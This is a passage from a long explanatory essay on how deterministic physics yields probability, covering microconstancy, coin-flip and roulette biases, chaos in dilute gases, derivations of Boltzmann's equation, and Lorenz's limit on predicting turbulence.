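In *Probability Out Of Determinism*, the philosopher Michael Strevens calls a process microconstant if the same proportion of starting states leads to a given result in every small range, except ranges too small to contain several bands. He calls that proportion the strike ratio. A wheel with equal red and black sectors has a strike ratio of one half for red, which would become one third if only a third of the sectors were red. Any sufficiently smooth spread of starting speeds gives red with a frequency roughly equal to the strike ratio.

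The strike ratio depends on how an object moves as well as on its shape. Mahadevan and Yong ask how thick a coin must be to land on its edge a third of the time. If every orientation is equally likely, the thickness should be about 0.35 times the diameter, an answer usually credited to John von Neumann. But a coin that spins end over end passes through only some of those orientations, so its thickness should be about 0.58 times the diameter.

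In *Bigger than Chaos*, Strevens uses microconstancy to explain why systems with many interacting parts often follow simple large-scale laws. Schwarz's *Notes on Strevens, Bigger than Chaos* gives the example of a rabbit population in which each rabbit has a 5% chance of dying within a month. If no rabbits are born and the deaths are independent, we can predict that the population will probably shrink by about 5% a month without knowing which rabbits are close to a hungry fox. With 10,000 rabbits, the number of deaths would typically be within about 22 of the expected 500.

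Independence is harder to establish, because rabbits affect one another and share the same foxes. Hopf found that microconstant processes can remove correlations. For example, even if two wheels tend to start at similar speeds, the colours they land on will be almost independent if the joint distribution of their speeds is smooth across the narrow bands. Strevens extends this result to some interacting processes and to some sequences in which each outcome becomes the next starting state.

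Schwarz is not convinced that the argument about wheels extends to rabbits. The derivation for ecosystems is only a sketch, and he doubts that anyone could complete it even in principle, because no precise laws govern the behaviour of individual rabbits and no ecosystem is fully isolated. This is a fair criticism of the book's most ambitious claim. The argument is much stronger for wheels and coins, whose mechanics physicists can write down.

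### When the argument fails

The method fails if the starting states are not spread smoothly over many bands. However narrow the sectors on a wheel are, the distribution of starting speeds could in principle peak on every red band and dip on every black one, and red would then come up almost every time. A distribution narrow enough to fit inside one band has the same effect. Persi Diaconis, a statistician who later studied wobbling coins, had engineers build a mechanical coin flipper. According to Texas Public Radio's *the not so random coin toss* (2004), he found that a coin launched in exactly the same way lands the same way.

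Good measurements can narrow the range of likely outcomes for one observer without changing the overall frequencies. A gambler who measures the motion of a roulette wheel and its ball after their release knows much more about the starting state than someone who bets beforehand. *Predicting the outcome of roulette* (2012) notes that casinos make prediction easier by building nearly perfect wheels. Removing the wheel's bias prevents gamblers from exploiting uneven frequencies but also makes the motion more regular. The gambler who measures that motion can beat the odds on individual spins even when each pocket comes up equally often in the long run.

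The smoothness assumption needs a justification. The mechanics of the wheel cannot rule out a run of a thousand reds without some assumption about which starting speeds are common. Strevens relies on facts about how often different starting states actually occur, while Gallow, in *A Subjectivist’s Guide to Deterministic Chance*, relies on what it is reasonable to believe about them in advance. The assumption is plausible when a person spins the wheel by hand, because they have no obvious way to favour hundreds of separate narrow bands of speed.

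### What 350,757 coin flips showed

A real coin usually wobbles as it spins, and the wobble leaves a trace of its starting position. Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery worked out the effect in 2007. Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) explains it by following an imaginary arrow that points straight out of the side that starts facing up. During the flight, the arrow circles around a fixed direction, the coin's angular momentum, at a constant angle ψ. If θ measures how far around the circle the arrow has moved, its upward component is

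cos²ψ + sin²ψ cos θ

The starting side faces up whenever this is positive. The second term is positive half the time, but the first is never negative, so it gives the starting side an advantage. If the coin is equally likely to be caught at any point of the circle, the probability that it lands on its starting side is

p = 1/2 + (1/π) arcsin(cot²ψ)

for angles between 45 and 90 degrees. At 90 degrees the coin turns purely end over end and p is one half. At 80 degrees p is about 51%, and below 45 degrees the coin never turns over at all, although it may look as if it does. In Strevens's terms, the wobble changes the strike ratio. A faster toss makes the stripes narrower, but those for the starting side remain slightly wider than the others, so it does not remove the bias.

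Diaconis and his colleagues used measurements of real tosses to predict that a coin lands on the same side it started about 51% of the time. In *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (2023), Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues tested this prediction with 350,757 flips by 48 people, using 44 kinds of coin. Each person flipped in series of about 100, choosing the first starting side at random and starting each later flip from the side the coin had just landed on. They caught the coin by hand, repeated the flip if they dropped it, and filmed the sessions.

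The coin landed on its starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8% of the time. If the true probability were one half, chance would typically shift the percentage by about 0.08 points in this many flips. The observed excess is roughly nine times that, too large to be ordinary luck. A same-side rate of 50.8% corresponds to an angle of about 81 degrees in the formula. Heads came up 175,421 times, or 50.0% of the time, with no sign that this rate differed between coins.

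The size of the same-side bias differed between people. One person's coin landed on its starting side in 60.1% of 2,800 flips, far more than chance would explain, while many others were close to 50%. When Bartoš and colleagues left out the four people with results above 53%, the overall figure fell only to 50.6%. The bias also shrank with practice, with the same-side rate falling from an estimated 51.5% at the beginning to almost 50% after about 10,000 flips. People may have learned to toss with less wobble, although tiredness or fading attention could also explain the change.

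The participants knew the hypothesis, so some could have influenced their results. Bartoš and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the videos showed nothing suspicious, but they recommend a study whose participants don't know its purpose. Earlier data also suggest that coins favor the starting side, but less clearly. In a 40,000-flip experiment, one student got the starting side 10,231 times out of 20,000 and another only 10,014 times. In an informal replication, 820 people got the starting side in 50.9% of 8,200 flips, but with so few flips, the difference from one half could easily be chance.

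The starting side therefore affects the statistics as well as the individual results. The share of heads stayed at one half because the two biases cancelled, with coins starting heads up and tails up about equally often. If every flip had started heads up, about 50.8% would have landed heads, and more flips would only have made the excess clearer.

A gambler who knows the starting side can profit by betting on it. Bartoš and colleagues estimate the gain at 19 dollars over a thousand one-dollar bets, based on coins landing on their starting side about 51% of the time, averaged across people. They suggest hiding the starting side when a coin toss decides something important.

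## The air in a sealed box

A litre of air at room temperature and normal pressure contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules. Each is about 0.37 nanometres across. It moves at about 470 metres per second and travels about 66 nanometres between collisions, so it collides about seven billion times a second. Every collision magnifies small errors, as the disks do in Heninger's pinball game, so the exact motion quickly becomes unpredictable. Yet a gauge on a sealed box of this air shows a nearly constant pressure.

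### How fast errors grow in a gas

The Soviet physicist Nikolai Krylov estimated the Lyapunov exponent of a dilute gas by following the error in one molecule's motion from collision to collision. Van Zon, van Beijeren and Dellago (1998) retrace his argument in *Largest Lyapunov Exponent for Many Particle Systems at Low Densities*. The geometry is the same as in pinball, except that the distance l a molecule flies between collisions replaces the gap between disks. Each collision multiplies the error by roughly l/σ, where σ is the diameter of a molecule. In air, this ratio is about 180.

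The thinner the gas, the further its molecules fly and the larger this factor becomes. Krylov's result is usually written in terms of the reduced density ñ = Nσ³/V, where N is the number of molecules and V the volume:

λ = ν ln(α/ñ)

Here ν is the number of collisions each molecule has per second, and α is a constant of order one. With a round factor of 200 per collision, λ for air is about 7 × 10^9 × ln 200, or 3.7 × 10^10 per second.

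This estimate is too low because it treats the other molecules as fixed obstacles. In a real gas, a molecule often hits another whose error is already much larger, and that larger error then determines the error of both. Van Zon, van Beijeren and Dellago modelled this by giving each molecule a watch that counts how many times its error has grown by the factor α/ñ. When two molecules collide, both watches change to the higher of their two readings plus one.

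Let C_k be the share of watches that read k or less, and measure time τ in units of the average time between a molecule's collisions. If molecules meet at random, then

dC_k/dτ = (C_{k−1})² − C_k

The squared term appears because a watch reads k or less after a collision only if both watches read k − 1 or less before it. Over time the readings form a front that moves towards higher values at a steady speed w. Far ahead of the front, the share of watches falls off exponentially at some rate γ, and putting this into the equation gives

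w = (2e^γ − 1)/γ

The smallest speed this allows is 4.311, and a front that starts from any realistic set of readings settles at that speed. The corrected exponent is therefore 4.311 times Krylov's, or about 1.6 × 10^11 per second for air, which means that errors double about every four trillionths of a second.

The watches advance by more than one unit per collision because their readings differ. According to *Front propagation techniques to calculate the largest Lyapunov exponent* (2002), in each collision time the average reading rises by one unit plus half the average difference between watches. A speed of 4.311 therefore implies an average difference of 6.6 units. Each unit represents a factor of 200 in error, so the errors of two randomly picked molecules typically differ by a factor of about 10^15.

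Simulations support the clock model once the number of particles is taken into account. An earlier simulation of 64 hard disks had given a speed of about 3.3. Van Zon and colleagues ran the model with up to half a million watches and found that the speed approaches 4.311 very slowly as the number of watches grows. New simulations of disks and spheres followed the same curve. The review *Front propagation into unstable states* classes this as a "pulled" front, whose speed depends on its leading edge. With few particles, there are too few watches far ahead to pull the rest along at full speed. The speed in a litre of air would be less than 0.2% below 4.311, according to the formula that fits the larger simulations.

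*Kinetic Theory Estimates for the Kolmogorov-Sinai Entropy and the Largest Lyapunov Exponents* (1999) mentions weak numerical signs that the exponent grows without limit, in proportion to ln N, as particles are added. Slow convergence could also explain these signs, since a slow approach to 4.311 looks much like logarithmic growth over the range simulated. The clock model alone cannot show which is right, though, because it ignores local differences in density and temperature.

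### An electron at the edge of the universe

The gravity of one electron at the edge of the universe is enough to completely change the trajectories of air molecules after about 60 collisions. This result comes from an exercise in Padmanabhan's *Theoretical Astrophysics*, which Hammett quotes on a page at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory.

The edge of the observable universe is about 4.4 × 10^26 metres away. The gravity of an electron of mass m at that distance R accelerates everything in the box at Gm/R², or about 3 × 10^−94 metres per second squared. In the 1.4 × 10^−10 seconds between collisions, this moves a molecule by about 3 × 10^−114 metres.

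But a push that moves the whole box equally does not change which molecules collide. What matters is that the electron pulls slightly harder on the near side of the box than on the far side. For two molecules 10 centimetres apart, the pull differs by about 5 parts in 10^28, which leaves a relative shift of about 1.4 × 10^−141 metres. To reach the diameter of a molecule, this has to grow by a factor of about 10^131. If each collision multiplies it by 200, the number of collisions required is

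n = 131.4 / log₁₀ 200 ≈ 57

At seven billion collisions a second, 57 collisions take about eight billionths of a second, less time than light takes to travel three metres.

The answer depends little on the details. Ignoring the difference between near and far would make the initial disturbance 10^27 times larger but would save only 12 collisions. With the factor of 4,000 that Albrecht and Phillips used for air, mostly because they assumed a longer free path, the total would be 37. The clock model suggests that a typical molecule needs even fewer collisions of its own, perhaps 15, because it picks up errors that other molecules have already magnified. (All this treats molecules as classical balls. In real air, quantum uncertainty blurs their paths within a single collision.)

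### How steady the pressure is

Pressure comes from a huge number of molecules hitting a surface. Molecules can freely enter and leave a litre of air in the middle of a room. If they move independently, the number inside follows the 1/√N rule, and the pressure varies by about the same proportion.

| Side of a cube of air | Molecules inside | Typical relative fluctuation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 centimetres (one litre) | 2.5 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^−12 |
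| 1 millimetre | 2.5 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^−9 |
| 1 micrometre | 2.5 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^−4 |
| 10 nanometres | 25 | 0.2 |

These fluctuations cause thermal noise in moving air but are far too small to notice in a litre. A 1% change in the number of molecules would be more than a billion times the typical fluctuation. Its probability is around one in 10^(5 × 10^17), so nobody will ever see it happen by chance.

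Sealing the box makes the pressure steadier still, because no molecules can enter or leave and the total energy stays constant. If the molecules had only the energy of their motion through space, the pressure averaged over the box would be exactly two thirds of the energy per unit of volume and could not vary. Air molecules also spin, and energy passing between their spin and their motion through space makes the pressure vary by about 1/√N.

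A real gauge responds only to the molecules that hit it during a reading. About 3 × 10^20 of them strike a square centimetre in a millisecond, so the reading would vary by around 6 parts in 10^11, which is too little for any ordinary gauge to detect.

### Does chaos keep the pressure steady?

An idealized gas isn't chaotic if its molecules pass straight through one another and bounce only off the smooth, flat walls of a rectangular box. If two runs differ slightly in one molecule's velocity, the gap between them grows only in proportion to time, and the other molecules are unaffected. But if the molecules start out evenly spread and moving in random directions, the pressure is just as steady as in ordinary air, because there are just as many molecules and their total energy is just as constant. Chaos therefore can't be what keeps the pressure steady.

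The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, a founder of the statistical theory of gases in the 19th century, looked for an explanation in ergodicity. If the gas is ergodic, its pressure averaged over a long enough time must equal the average over all states with the same energy. But one trajectory would take far too long to visit those states. Even if we record only which half of the box each molecule is in, there are about 10^(7.5 × 10^21) possible arrangements, while a litre of air would have had only about 10^49 collisions since the universe began. A gauge settles in a fraction of a second, when the gas has visited practically none of its possible states. The gas of non-interacting molecules isn't even ergodic, since no molecule ever changes its speed.

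In the 1940s, the mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin showed that ergodicity is mostly unnecessary for quantities like pressure. Such a quantity is a sum of N small contributions, one from each molecule, so its value is nearly the same in almost all states with a given energy. Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of exceptions. In a litre of air, at most about one state in 25 billion has a pressure that differs from the average by more than one part in a million, and the true share is far smaller.

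Khinchin's argument also covers averages over time. The motion preserves the volume of any set of states, so the time average of the pressure cannot vary more from one starting state to another than the pressure at a single moment does. The original proof assumed that the total energy is the sum of the molecules' separate energies, which is a good approximation for a dilute gas. Later work extended the argument to short-range forces. *Kinetic Theory of Dynamical Systems* (van Zon, van Beijeren and Dorfman, 1999) likewise concludes that much of the theory of equilibrium can rest on laws of large numbers, without strict ergodicity.

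A third account, called typicality, applies the same idea to how a gas changes: almost all starting states that look alike on a large scale will go on to behave alike on a large scale. "Almost all" only has a meaning once we have chosen a way to measure sets of states, usually their volume. This choice is a version of the assumption that someone spinning a roulette wheel does not favour hundreds of separate bands of speed, and it does not follow from the mechanics of the gas.

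Typicality also doesn't identify which individual states behave normally. Dekkers and Landsman (2025), in *Irreversibility and randomness*, compare this with coin tosses. By the law of large numbers, the share of heads approaches one half in almost every infinite sequence, but the law doesn't identify the exceptions. In the theory of algorithmic randomness, a sequence is random if, roughly, no program much shorter than the sequence can generate it, and every random sequence has the right share of heads. Dekkers and Landsman prove similar results for two toy models of a gas, but the full equations for colliding spheres are still too complicated. The test is stricter than necessary, since many non-random sequences also contain heads half the time. Also, nobody can write down a particular sequence and prove that it is random, although almost all sequences are.

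Khinchin's argument is enough to explain why the pressure stays steady. It doesn't explain how a gas that starts in an unusual state reaches an ordinary one, a process in which collisions matter.

### What collisions add

Suppose that every molecule in the box starts out moving straight left or straight right. The pressure on the two end walls is then three times normal, and the pressure on the other four is zero. If the molecules pass through one another, the pressures stay that way forever. If they collide, they scatter in all directions, and the pressure on the six walls becomes nearly equal after each molecule has had a few collisions, which takes about a billionth of a second in air.

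The baker's map, a very simple chaotic system that van Zon, van Beijeren and Dorfman discuss, shows how this kind of evening out can happen without any information being lost. The state is a point (x, y) in a square. At each step, the map stretches the square to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle and stacks the right half on top of the left. Every step can be undone, and areas never change. Now take a large number of points and ignore their heights. If W is their density at each horizontal position x, then the next density is

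next W(x) = ½[W(x/2) + W((x + 1)/2)]

If the density starts as 2x, so that most points lie on the right, it becomes x + ½ after one step and x/2 + ¾ after two. The slope halves with each step, and the density soon becomes almost even. The original pattern still exists in the full square, as a stack of ever thinner layers, but we can no longer see it in x alone. Ignoring y is an example of coarse-graining, which means treating states as the same when they differ only in details below a chosen level.

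Some properties of a gas take far longer to even out than its trajectories take to diverge. Collisions can change a molecule's direction at once, but they can't create or destroy mass, momentum or energy, so these have to travel across the box to even out. A pressure difference crosses a 10-centimetre box at the speed of sound, in about 0.3 milliseconds. A smell takes minutes to spread that far through still air. By then an unmeasurably small error has had time to change every molecule's path billions of times over. So the Lyapunov exponent alone is little help in predicting how long a large-scale difference will last.

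### From colliding spheres to flowing air

In 1872 Boltzmann proposed an equation for how a dilute gas evolves. It describes the gas by a function f(t, x, v), the density of molecules at position x with velocity v at time t:

∂f/∂t + v · ∇f = gains − losses

The left side describes molecules in free flight. The right side gives the rates at which collisions knock molecules into and out of the velocity v. To calculate these rates, Boltzmann multiplied the densities of the two colliding kinds of molecule, which is correct only if molecules about to collide are statistically independent. Physicists call this assumption molecular chaos, but it is unrelated to sensitive dependence.

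The assumption is hard to justify because collisions create correlations. Two molecules that have just collided have related velocities, so they are not independent if they meet again, directly or through a chain of other molecules. In 1975 the mathematician Oscar Lanford proved that these repeat meetings don't matter in a very thin gas of hard spheres. But his proof works only for a small fraction of the average time between collisions (Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026, *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics*). In room air that would be less than a ten-billionth of a second.

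Nearly fifty years later, *Long time derivation of Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics* (Deng, Hani and Ma, 2024) removed this restriction. Its proof covers any length of time for which Boltzmann's equation has a well-behaved solution. The proof takes the number of spheres N to infinity and their diameter ε to zero while keeping Nε² constant, so that each sphere keeps colliding at about the same rate. In this limit, the share of spheres in any region of positions and velocities approaches the share that Boltzmann's equation gives. Bodineau and colleagues describe the result as a law of large numbers. It applies to sums over a great many spheres and does not make the path of a single sphere easier to predict.

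A repeat meeting between spheres is unlikely when they are tiny, because they must be aimed very precisely. But spheres can meet again in an enormous number of ways, and the main difficulty was to show that the probability is small enough to offset that number. Deng, Hani and Ma divided time into short layers, classified the possible patterns of collisions and cut the complicated ones into small pieces whose probabilities they could estimate. They adapted the method from earlier work by Deng and Hani on interacting waves.

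The first proof was for a gas in infinite space, where spheres eventually fly apart and stop colliding. Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, extended it to a box in which a sphere that leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite one. They then combined it with existing results to derive the equations of fluid flow, including the Euler equations and the Navier–Stokes equations for incompressible flow. David Hilbert had asked for such a derivation in 1900. Kenig (2026), in *On particles and waves*, describes the work as solving that problem for a thin gas of hard spheres. The work contributed to Deng's Fields Medal in 2026.

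The theorem's assumptions limit how directly it applies to real air:

- The spheres interact only by contact, whereas real molecules also attract one another at a distance.
- The gas becomes infinitely thin in the limit. In room air, molecules fill about 0.07% of the space, so this is a good approximation, but in water it would not be.
- The spheres start at random and almost independently of one another, apart from not overlapping.
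- The solutions must stay smooth, which excludes shock waves.

Bodineau and colleagues write that deriving fluid equations directly for dense fluids is "far from being understood" and that the case of long-range forces is still fully open. Full proofs for dense fluids exist only for models that add randomness to the motion.

### Why the gas does not run backwards

Newton's laws work equally well forward and backward in time, but Boltzmann's equation does not. It predicts that gas released in one corner of a box will spread out and never return. In 1876 the physicist Josef Loschmidt objected that, under Newton's laws, reversing every molecule's velocity would send the gas back into the corner. Quanta Magazine's *Epic Effort to Ground Physics in Math Opens Up the Secrets* (2025) presents the new proof as rigorously resolving this paradox by showing that such returns have practically no chance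 of happening.

That is right for a gas that starts with independent molecules. Dekkers and Landsman point out that in Loschmidt's reversed gas, the molecules about to collide are those that have just collided, so they are strongly correlated and Boltzmann's equation doesn't apply. The proof also shows that if the molecules are independent at one moment, the gas spreads out from that moment both forwards and backwards in time. The theorem therefore doesn't give time a direction. It also doesn't explain why real gases start with independent molecules, which Dekkers and Landsman regard as a major open problem.

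Chaos helps to explain why nobody sees a gas run in reverse, even after careful preparation. To return to its corner, a gas that has spread for one millisecond would have to retrace about seven million collisions per molecule. If a disturbance as small as the distant electron's gravity acted only on the way back, it would put the molecules on different paths after about 60 collisions, and the gas would almost certainly stay spread out. States that lead back to the corner are therefore extremely fragile as well as rare, while the same disturbance would only turn an ordinary state into another ordinary state.

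### When small fluctuations become large

The 1/√N rule depends on molecules varying independently, which they do not do near a critical point. A critical point is the temperature and pressure at which the difference between a liquid and its vapour disappears. For carbon dioxide, this is about 31 °C and 73 times normal atmospheric pressure. The fluid becomes very easy to compress near this point, and its molecules gather and disperse together over distances much larger than a single molecule.

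In a region that molecules can enter and leave, the relative fluctuation in their number is

√(K/N)

where K compares how easily the fluid compresses with how easily an ideal gas of the same density and temperature does. For an ideal gas K is 1, which gives the usual rule. If K reaches a million, the fluctuations are a thousand times larger. Near the critical point, patches of higher and lower density grow to about the wavelength of light and scatter it, so a clear fluid turns milky. A large enough sample still has a steady average density, because it contains many separate patches. Exactly at the critical point, however, there is no limit to how large the patches can be.

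Supercooled water shows a different kind of failure. Very pure water can remain liquid well below 0 °C, and tiny droplets can do so almost down to −40 °C. Ice is the more stable form at these temperatures, but a new crystal also needs a surface, which costs energy. For a crystal of radius r, the total cost is

4πr²γ − (4/3)πr³g

where γ is the energy per unit of surface and g is the energy gained per unit of volume by freezing. The cost rises until r reaches 2γ/g and then falls. A smaller crystal therefore tends to melt again, while a larger one tends to keep growing. At −20 °C the critical radius is about 3 nanometres, so the crystal needs a few thousand molecules.

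Random motion keeps forming clusters of ice that melt again. When one of them happens to pass the critical size, it spreads through the whole sample. About a quarter of the water freezes almost at once, and the heat this releases warms everything from −20 °C to 0 °C. A fluctuation among a few thousand molecules has then changed the temperature of perhaps 10^22. (In most natural water, a speck of dust starts the freezing at a higher temperature.)

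Knowing only the temperature and pressure, nobody can predict when a particular droplet will freeze. But among many separate droplets, the number that freeze each minute is as predictable as the number of deaths each month in a large rabbit population.

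## Turbulent air, from molecular noise to large eddies

The pressure in a sealed box of still air stays steady because the random motions of its molecules average out. A gust of wind also contains too many molecules for their jostling to affect it directly. But wind is turbulent. It consists of swirls, or eddies, of many sizes, and small eddies can pass a disturbance on to larger ones. Lorenz argued in 1969 that this puts a fixed limit on how far ahead anyone can predict such a flow, however good the measurements are.

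### Eddies of every size

On a breezy day, the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere contains eddies about a kilometre across. These break up into smaller eddies, which break up in turn. Energy passes from larger eddies to smaller ones at a steady rate ε until the eddies are so small that viscosity, the internal friction of the air, turns the energy into heat. *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical value of ε as 0.04 watts per kilogram of air.

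The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed in 1941 that the motion of all but the largest and smallest eddies depends only on ε and on their size ℓ. The only speed that can be built from these two quantities is (εℓ)^(1/3), apart from a constant factor. The time an eddy takes to turn over once is its size divided by its speed:

τ = ε^(−1/3) ℓ^(2/3)

With ε = 0.04, a one-kilometre eddy turns over in about 292 seconds and a ten-centimetre eddy in about 0.6 seconds. The smallest eddies, about half a millimetre across, turn over in 0.02 seconds.

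### Lorenz's limit

Suppose a forecaster knows the exact state of every eddy except the very smallest. After about one turnover, the small eddies are far from their forecast positions and have disturbed the eddies twice their size. Those eddies take about one turnover of their own to disturb the next size up, and so on until the error reaches the largest eddies.

Each halving of size multiplies the turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. The total time for an error to climb from infinitely small eddies to the kilometre-wide ones is therefore

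292 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) = 292 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 790 seconds

The series has infinitely many terms but a finite sum, because the steps at the bottom take almost no time.

| Size of the eddies where the error starts | Time until it reaches the kilometre-wide eddies |
|---|---|
| 1 kilometre | 292 seconds |
| 125 metres | 666 seconds |
| 8 metres | 771 seconds |
| 1 metre | 785 seconds |
| 1 millimetre | 790 seconds |

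A forecaster who can already measure every eddy down to one metre would gain only five seconds of forecast range by measuring down to one millimetre. Perfect knowledge of everything smaller would add less than a tenth of a second. Lorenz wrote in his abstract that the horizon "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

This sum comes from the meteorologist Douglas Lilly in 1972, according to *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026). Lorenz reached the same conclusion with a statistical model of a two-dimensional flow. Detailed simulations of turbulence have since confirmed that errors spread from small eddies to large ones in this way.

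### How this differs from ordinary chaos

In ordinary chaos, the prediction horizon (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ) grows without limit as the initial error δ shrinks. Lilly's sum would do the same if every step took equally long, because starting the error at a smaller scale would add more steps of the same length. Eyink and Goldenfeld (2025), in *Beyond chaos*, complain that physicists and mathematicians have widely mistaken Lorenz's 1969 argument for an application of his three-equation model, although he took great care to distinguish the two.

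Valadão and colleagues describe both cases with a growth rate that depends on the size of the error. For an error of δ in the wind speed, larger than the speed of the smallest eddies but smaller than that of the largest, the rate is roughly

λ(δ) = ε/δ²

Small errors therefore grow much faster than large ones. Adding up the time spent at each size gives a horizon of about

T = (Δ² − δ²)/ε

If the initial error is a tenth of Δ, the horizon is already 99% of its maximum. Reducing the error to a hundredth of Δ raises the horizon to 99.99% of its maximum, whereas in ordinary chaos the same reduction would double the horizon.

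The ordinary formula does apply to errors too small to noticeably affect even the smallest eddies. Viscosity keeps the air smooth at that scale, so the growth rate levels off at about 50 per second. A forecaster could in principle extend the horizon by shrinking the initial error, but gaining one minute would require shrinking it by a further factor of about 10^1,300. The random motion of molecules disturbs the air far more than an error that small would.

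Lorenz's limit also requires a wide range of eddy sizes. The Reynolds number, which compares a flow's driving motion with its viscosity, measures the width of this range and is about 228 million for the breezy air described above. Yang, Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *Hierarchy of Extreme-Event Predictability in Turbulence Revealed by Machine Learning*, studied a two-dimensional flow with a Reynolds number of only 100. They trained a model to forecast sudden bursts in the flow, then removed everything smaller than about a quarter of the width of the box from its starting data. This made little difference to how far ahead the model could forecast, so the large structures set the forecast horizon in such a flow.

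### Can heat alone randomise the wind?

Even if nothing else disturbed the air, its molecules would still move at random. Physicists represent this by adding a noise term to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. If the size and speed of the largest eddies serve as the units, the equation for the velocity u is

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + (1/Re)∇²u + √Θ ∇·ξ

together with a term for whatever drives the wind. Here p is the pressure, Re is the Reynolds number and ξ is random noise. The term with 1/Re is the viscosity, and Θ sets the strength of the noise. For the breezy air, Bandak and colleagues calculate that Θ is about 2.6 × 10^−39, a number so small that it seems safe to ignore.

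They could not test this by solving the full equation, because simulations with thermal noise had reached Reynolds numbers of only about 500 for ordinary air flow. They used a shell model instead, which represents the flow with 40 eddy sizes, each half the previous one. A single complex number describes the motion at each size, and how it changes depends on the numbers for the two sizes above and the two below. Energy enters at the largest sizes, and viscosity removes it at the smallest. The model does not track where the eddies are, but it reproduces how energy moves between sizes.

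Bandak and colleagues ran this model many times from exactly the same starting state, changing only the random noise. The runs separated in three stages:

- At first the noise simply accumulated, and the variance between runs grew in proportion to time.
- Ordinary chaos among the smallest eddies then took over, and the variance grew exponentially. Ruelle had predicted this stage in 1979.
- Once the smallest eddies were fully random, the randomness climbed the ladder from size to size, as in Lorenz's argument.

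They counted a size as randomised when the variance between runs reached the average energy at that size. For eddies of about ten centimetres and larger, this took

t = 3.4 ε^(−1/3) ℓ^(2/3)

With ε = 0.04, the time in seconds is about 9.9 ℓ^(2/3), where ℓ is in metres.

| Eddy size | Time until thermal noise randomises it |
|---|---|
| 10 centimetres | 2 seconds |
| 1 metre | 10 seconds |
| 10 metres | 46 seconds |
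| 100 metres | 3.6 minutes |
| 1 kilometre | 17 minutes |

The formula amounts to 3.4 turnovers of the eddy in question. Lilly's sum gives 2.7, which is close for such a rough argument.

The strength of the noise does not appear in the formula because it affects only the first two stages, which are very short. Thermal noise takes roughly a sixth of a second to overwhelm the smallest eddies, according to an estimate in the paper's supplement. If the noise had a millionth of the energy, this would take only about an eighth of a second longer, and the kilometre-wide eddies would still become random after about 17 minutes.

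The formula should not be extended to whole weather systems. They are far wider than they are deep, so their eddies behave differently, and forecasters can predict them days ahead.

### The same odds from different noise

Bandak and colleagues also found that the probabilities at large scales do not depend on what kind of noise set off the randomness. In each of many runs, they recorded the speed at one eddy size at a fixed time. They raised the Reynolds number from about 6 million to 100 million, which weakened both the viscosity and the noise relative to the large eddies. The distribution of speeds settled into a fixed shape, tens of thousands of times wider than the direct effect of the noise. If the noise were directly responsible for the spread, the distribution should have narrowed towards a single value.

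Repeating this with noise distributed very differently across the eddy sizes produced the same shape. Without noise, every run at a given Reynolds number was identical, and the result did not settle on any value as the Reynolds number rose. Some noise is therefore necessary, but almost any noise is enough. Bandak and colleagues estimate that noise would be too weak only if its strength were below about e^(−√Re), which is around 10^−6,600 for the breezy air.

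A roulette wheel's odds are similarly insensitive to how the starting speeds vary, but the distributions for turbulent air still depend on the flow's starting state and the time elapsed. A forecaster who knows the current large eddies can give better probabilities for the next few minutes than long-run averages provide.

Some statistics lose even this dependence. In the shell model, the ratio of the speeds at neighbouring sizes reached its long-run distribution as soon as the randomness had passed those sizes. The average energy at each size hardly changed while the individual runs were separating. In other simulations too, thermal noise left the long-run statistics of turbulence unchanged, except among the smallest eddies.

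### Why the randomness does not fade with the noise

Physicists use the term spontaneous stochasticity for a flow that stays random even as its viscosity and noise both shrink towards zero. A simpler case, the gap r between two specks of dust carried by the wind, helps to explain how this is possible. In ordinary chaos, the gap grows in proportion to its size, so specks that start at exactly the same point stay together. In turbulence, the difference in wind speed between two points is proportional to the cube root of the distance between them. Leaving out constants, the equation for the gap is

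dr/dt = r^(1/3)

This equation has more than one solution that starts from zero. The gap r can stay at zero forever, or it can grow as r = (2t/3)^(3/2), so that the specks separate at once. The equation does not determine which will happen. A tiny random push is enough to start the separation, and after a while the gap no longer depends noticeably on the strength of the push.

In 1926, the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson found this kind of growth in balloon data. The square of the distance between balloons grew roughly as the cube of the time, which is what the second solution gives.

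A similar ambiguity affects the whole flow. Without viscosity and noise, the Navier–Stokes equations become the Euler equations, and mathematicians have proved that these have infinitely many solutions for some rough starting states. Real air has viscosity, which smooths out the flow at distances below about half a millimetre, so the equations without noise are still deterministic for real air. But a forecaster who cannot track the thermal noise has to treat the large eddies as random, as if their equations had many solutions.

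### How strong is the evidence?

A shell model is a drastic simplification, and Bandak and colleagues say their findings still need to be checked beyond it. They also used only two starting states, both already rough at nearly every size. One was an idealised flow that follows Kolmogorov's law exactly, and the other came from a simulation of developed turbulence.

Ortiz, Campolina and Mailybaev (2025), in *Spontaneous stochasticity in the fluctuating Navier-Stokes equations on a logarithmic lattice*, found the same effect in a different reduced model. Their model keeps the form of the three-dimensional equations, including the directions of the motion, but uses only a sparse set of wavelengths. A rough starting flow could become random immediately, while a smooth one first had to develop infinitely fine structure, which it did in a finite time. They note that nobody had yet looked for spontaneous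 stochasticity in the full three-dimensional equations, even numerically, because this could take thousands of enormous simulations.

Simulations of less simplified fluids give some support. Eyink and Goldenfeld cite cases in which two layers of fluid slide past each other or a heavy fluid sits on top of a light one. Both arrangements are unstable, and in the simulations tiny disturbances led to large random differences. Laboratory evidence is still inconclusive. Experiments can reach high Reynolds numbers, but tracking enough particles that start close together, and for long enough, is very hard.

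The evidence that errors spread from small eddies to large ones is therefore much stronger than the evidence that thermal noise alone would be enough to start this spread in real air. The uncertainty about thermal noise matters less for forecasting than it seems, because other small disturbances of the air are usually far larger.

### Does a butterfly's flap die out?

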